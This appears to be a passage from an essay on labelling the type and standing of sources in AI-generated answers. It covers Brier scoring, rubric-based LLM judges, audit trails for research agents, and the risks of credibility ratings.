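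The outcome is 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others, so zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. If the document is a preprint and the answer leads the reader to estimate 0.7 peer-reviewed, 0.2 preprint and 0.1 blog, the score is:

(0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14

With 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 instead, it is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14.

The score, where lower is better, favors labels that state uncertainty accurately. Suppose 70% of documents with a certain kind of incomplete record are preprints, 20% are peer-reviewed and 10% are blogs. A label with exactly these probabilities scores 0.46 on average, while one that always gives "preprint" a probability of 100% averages 0.60.

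But the Brier score ignores direction. The last column below measures it, counting one step up from preprint to peer-reviewed and one step down from preprint to blog:

| Peer-reviewed | Preprint | Blog | Brier score | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.14 | +0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 | +0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.14 | −0.6 |

The top row inflates the preprint's standing and the bottom row deflates it by the same amount, but both have the same Brier score. A developer who wants to reduce inflation would therefore have to track the shift as well.

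No published method appears to train a model on a score like this. The closest is Band and colleagues' reward, which also scores a reader's forecast, but the reader forecasts the answer to a question rather than the type of source. The main obstacle is getting the true labels. Indexes such as OpenAlex can identify many retractions, but distinguishing an opinion column from a news report, or a holding from dicta, often requires a person. Where a reliable record already gives the type, the system can copy it into the answer instead of estimating it.

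### Checking the finished answer

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into specific questions. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, a language model wrote 30 questions for judging summaries, six of them about certainty. Three of those six are whether the summary turns speculation into fact, whether it keeps claims with their original studies or people "without shifting responsibility or generalizing to broader consensus", and whether it drops hedges such as "may" and "suggests".

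An LLM judge answers each question on a scale from 1 to 10, the program averages the answers within each group, and a small model trained on English examples turns the averages into a verdict. On news summaries in eight other languages, balanced accuracy averaged 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when the same judge made a single overall judgment. These figures are for faithfulness in general, with no separate result for the questions about consensus or speculation, so how well a judge detects those errors is unknown.

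Averaging can also hide a serious error. A summary that scores 10 on five of the certainty questions and 1 on the question about consensus averages 8.5, even though it wrongly presents a whole field as agreeing. Developers concerned about authority inflation should look at the consensus score separately. They also need to score the questions so that a higher number is always better before averaging them, because "yes" is a good answer to some and a bad answer to others.

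A judge using a rubric can catch "scientists agree" when the source reports one trial, but it can catch a preprint described as "a peer-reviewed study" only if the text it is given shows that the source is a preprint.

An audit trail records how each claim came about. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose one for deep research agents. It links sources to steps of reasoning and those steps to the claims in the report, and marks each link as supporting, contradicting, refining or being a prerequisite. They suggest four measures:

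| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations whose source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

Three of these concern support and ease of checking. Contradiction transparency is more closely related to standing, since a report that discloses a conflict can't easily present one side as a consensus. Rasheed and colleagues also want the trail to record how reliable each source is. But their definition of a source contains only an identifier, a link, an excerpt and a time, with no field for document type or review status. An auditor could follow the trail from "a peer-reviewed study found" to a preprint and see nothing in the record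 to show that the description was wrong.

This is a proposal with a worked example, so there are no results on how well it performs. Adding the missing fields would be easy compared with building the trail, and would let software compare the answer's description of each source with the record.

### What accurate labels cost

Every label makes an answer longer. In Band and colleagues' sample biography of Rory Byrne, a designer of Formula One cars, six of the seven sentences state the model's confidence, three of them with percentages. If each sentence also gave the type, date and review status of its source, few people would finish the paragraph. Short labels such as "a preprint reports" add only a few words, so an answer could use them throughout and leave the other source details behind the link.

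Readers may also treat a label as conclusive. Zhou and colleagues warn that a user could read "none" in the final line as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge, even though the line is sometimes wrong. For high-stakes cases, they recommend rerunning the model with each piece of information removed in turn.

Rating a source's credibility is riskier than describing the source. A reader can check a description such as "preprint, posted in May" by opening the page, but a score such as "Credibility: 0.4" reflects the opinion of whoever chose the scale, which the reader can't see. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how AI models rate news outlets, compares the models' views with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. It cautions that the website's ratings are contested and centered on the English-speaking world, and it treats them as one professional standard, not the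 truth about any outlet.

Reliability weights can also underrate sound work from modest venues. A careful study on a university's website would get less weight than a weaker one in a well-known journal, and a correct minority view could be filtered out before the model reads it. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by adding identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A model trained that way couldn't cite a specialist's blog even when it had learned the fact there.

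A journal's prestige can also make a source seem stronger than it is. The 1980 letter on addiction appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so a system that weighted sources by journal would have ranked it near the top. Describing it as "a five-sentence letter about hospital patients" would have served doctors better.
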